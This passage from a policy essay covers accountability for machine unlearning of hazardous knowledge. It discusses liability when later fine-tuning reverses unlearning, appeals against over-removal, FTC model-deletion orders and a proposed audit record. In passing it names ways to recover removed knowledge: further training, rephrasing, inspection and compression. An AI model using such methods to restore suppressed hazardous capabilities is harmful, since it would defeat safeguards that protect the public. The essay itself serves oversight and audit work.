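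The developer could have tested for this before release. The second company could have repeated the hazardous-knowledge test after its own training, but only if it knew about the unlearning and had a test to run. The deployer could have added a filter. Under a sensible rule, each company would be responsible for what it could have found out, and the developer would be responsible for all of it if it told the others nothing.

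EU law does not deal well with companies that reverse unlearning. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Reversing unlearning takes a tiny fraction of that, so it would not normally trigger those duties.

If a removal goes too far, the people affected have little recourse. The gene therapist can apply for the unrestricted model, which Li and colleagues suggested offering to approved users. But the company that removed her subject also decides whether to approve her, and nobody outside the company has to hear an appeal. Someone who wants a model to stop repeating false claims about her has more recourse, at least in the EU, because she can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court. Scientists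 have no similar right to useful knowledge in a commercial product, and it would be strange to give them one for every subject. A more modest right would be to receive a reason and have someone who did not choose the forget set review the decision by a fixed date.

Such a review has little effect unless the company can reverse the removal, so the company has to keep the weights from before unlearning. Some audits need them too. But the weights still contain the dangerous knowledge, so the company must guard them as carefully as if it had removed nothing.

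Open-weight models have to be audited before release, because no appeal or court order can change a copy that someone has already downloaded. A developer that removed too much can publish a better version, and people who want the missing knowledge will switch to it. But if the developer removed too little, the people most likely to misuse what remains will keep the old copy.

### Deleting the whole model

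The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models and algorithms outright, a blunter remedy than unlearning. In 2021 it ordered the photo storage app company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In a 2023 case, the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, to delete the system's images and anything developed from them, and to tell other companies that held the images to do the same.

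Deleting a model avoids the question of what remains in its weights, although the FTC still had to rely on Everalbum's statement that no copy survived. The Rite Aid order could extend to other companies because Rite Aid knew who they were, whereas a developer of open-weight models doesn't know who has copies. These were also specialised systems. Deleting a general model that millions of people use, because of one category of data, would be much harder to justify. A regulator might prefer to order unlearning, but it would then need a way to check the result.

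The FTC's current inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI could give the agency access to the relevant records. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October 2026 that the FTC had demanded information from both companies. The demands, which cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, run to 50 pages for each company, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

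The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised that its model had lost all knowledge of biological weapons when the company had only suppressed the answers, the FTC might well call that deceptive. It would have a weaker case against a company that removed too much and admitted it. An FTC inquiry can help keep companies honest about a removal, but it gives the gene therapist no way to contest one.

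### What an accountable removal would record

A company could publish most of the record below and show the hazardous parts only to auditors. The second column marks what someone already does.

| Item in the record | Already practised? |
|---|---|
| The harm, who chose it and why they drew the line there | Yes, in research: Li and colleagues explained most of this for WMDP |
| Whether the company retrained, used approximate unlearning or suppressed answers | In part: Anthropic named techniques for its June 2026 limits |
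| A public description of the forget set | In part: *BioDisclose* has a similar plan for a hazardous benchmark |
| A hash of the forget set, published before the audit | No known example |
| The full forget set, for approved outsiders | Yes, in research: CAIS and SecureBio offered it on request |
| The retain set and the weight α on it | Yes, in research: Li and colleagues published both |
| What the model lost in each neighbouring subject | Yes, in research: Li and colleagues reported four subjects |
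| Attempts to recover the knowledge by rephrasing, inspection, compression and further training | In part: researchers do this, usually one or two methods at a time |
| A log of the procedure that an outsider can verify | Only as research, such as *zkUnlearner* |
| The auditors' access, time and limits, and what the company redacted | In part: the terms of the OpenAI investigation are public |
| A notice to users whose answers the removal affects | For filters only: Anthropic does this for blocked requests |
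| A test that other companies can repeat after fine-tuning | In part: WMDP is public, but it can miss suppressed knowledge |
| Who hears appeals, by what date, and what they decided | For personal data in the EU; only a proposal for pathogen data |
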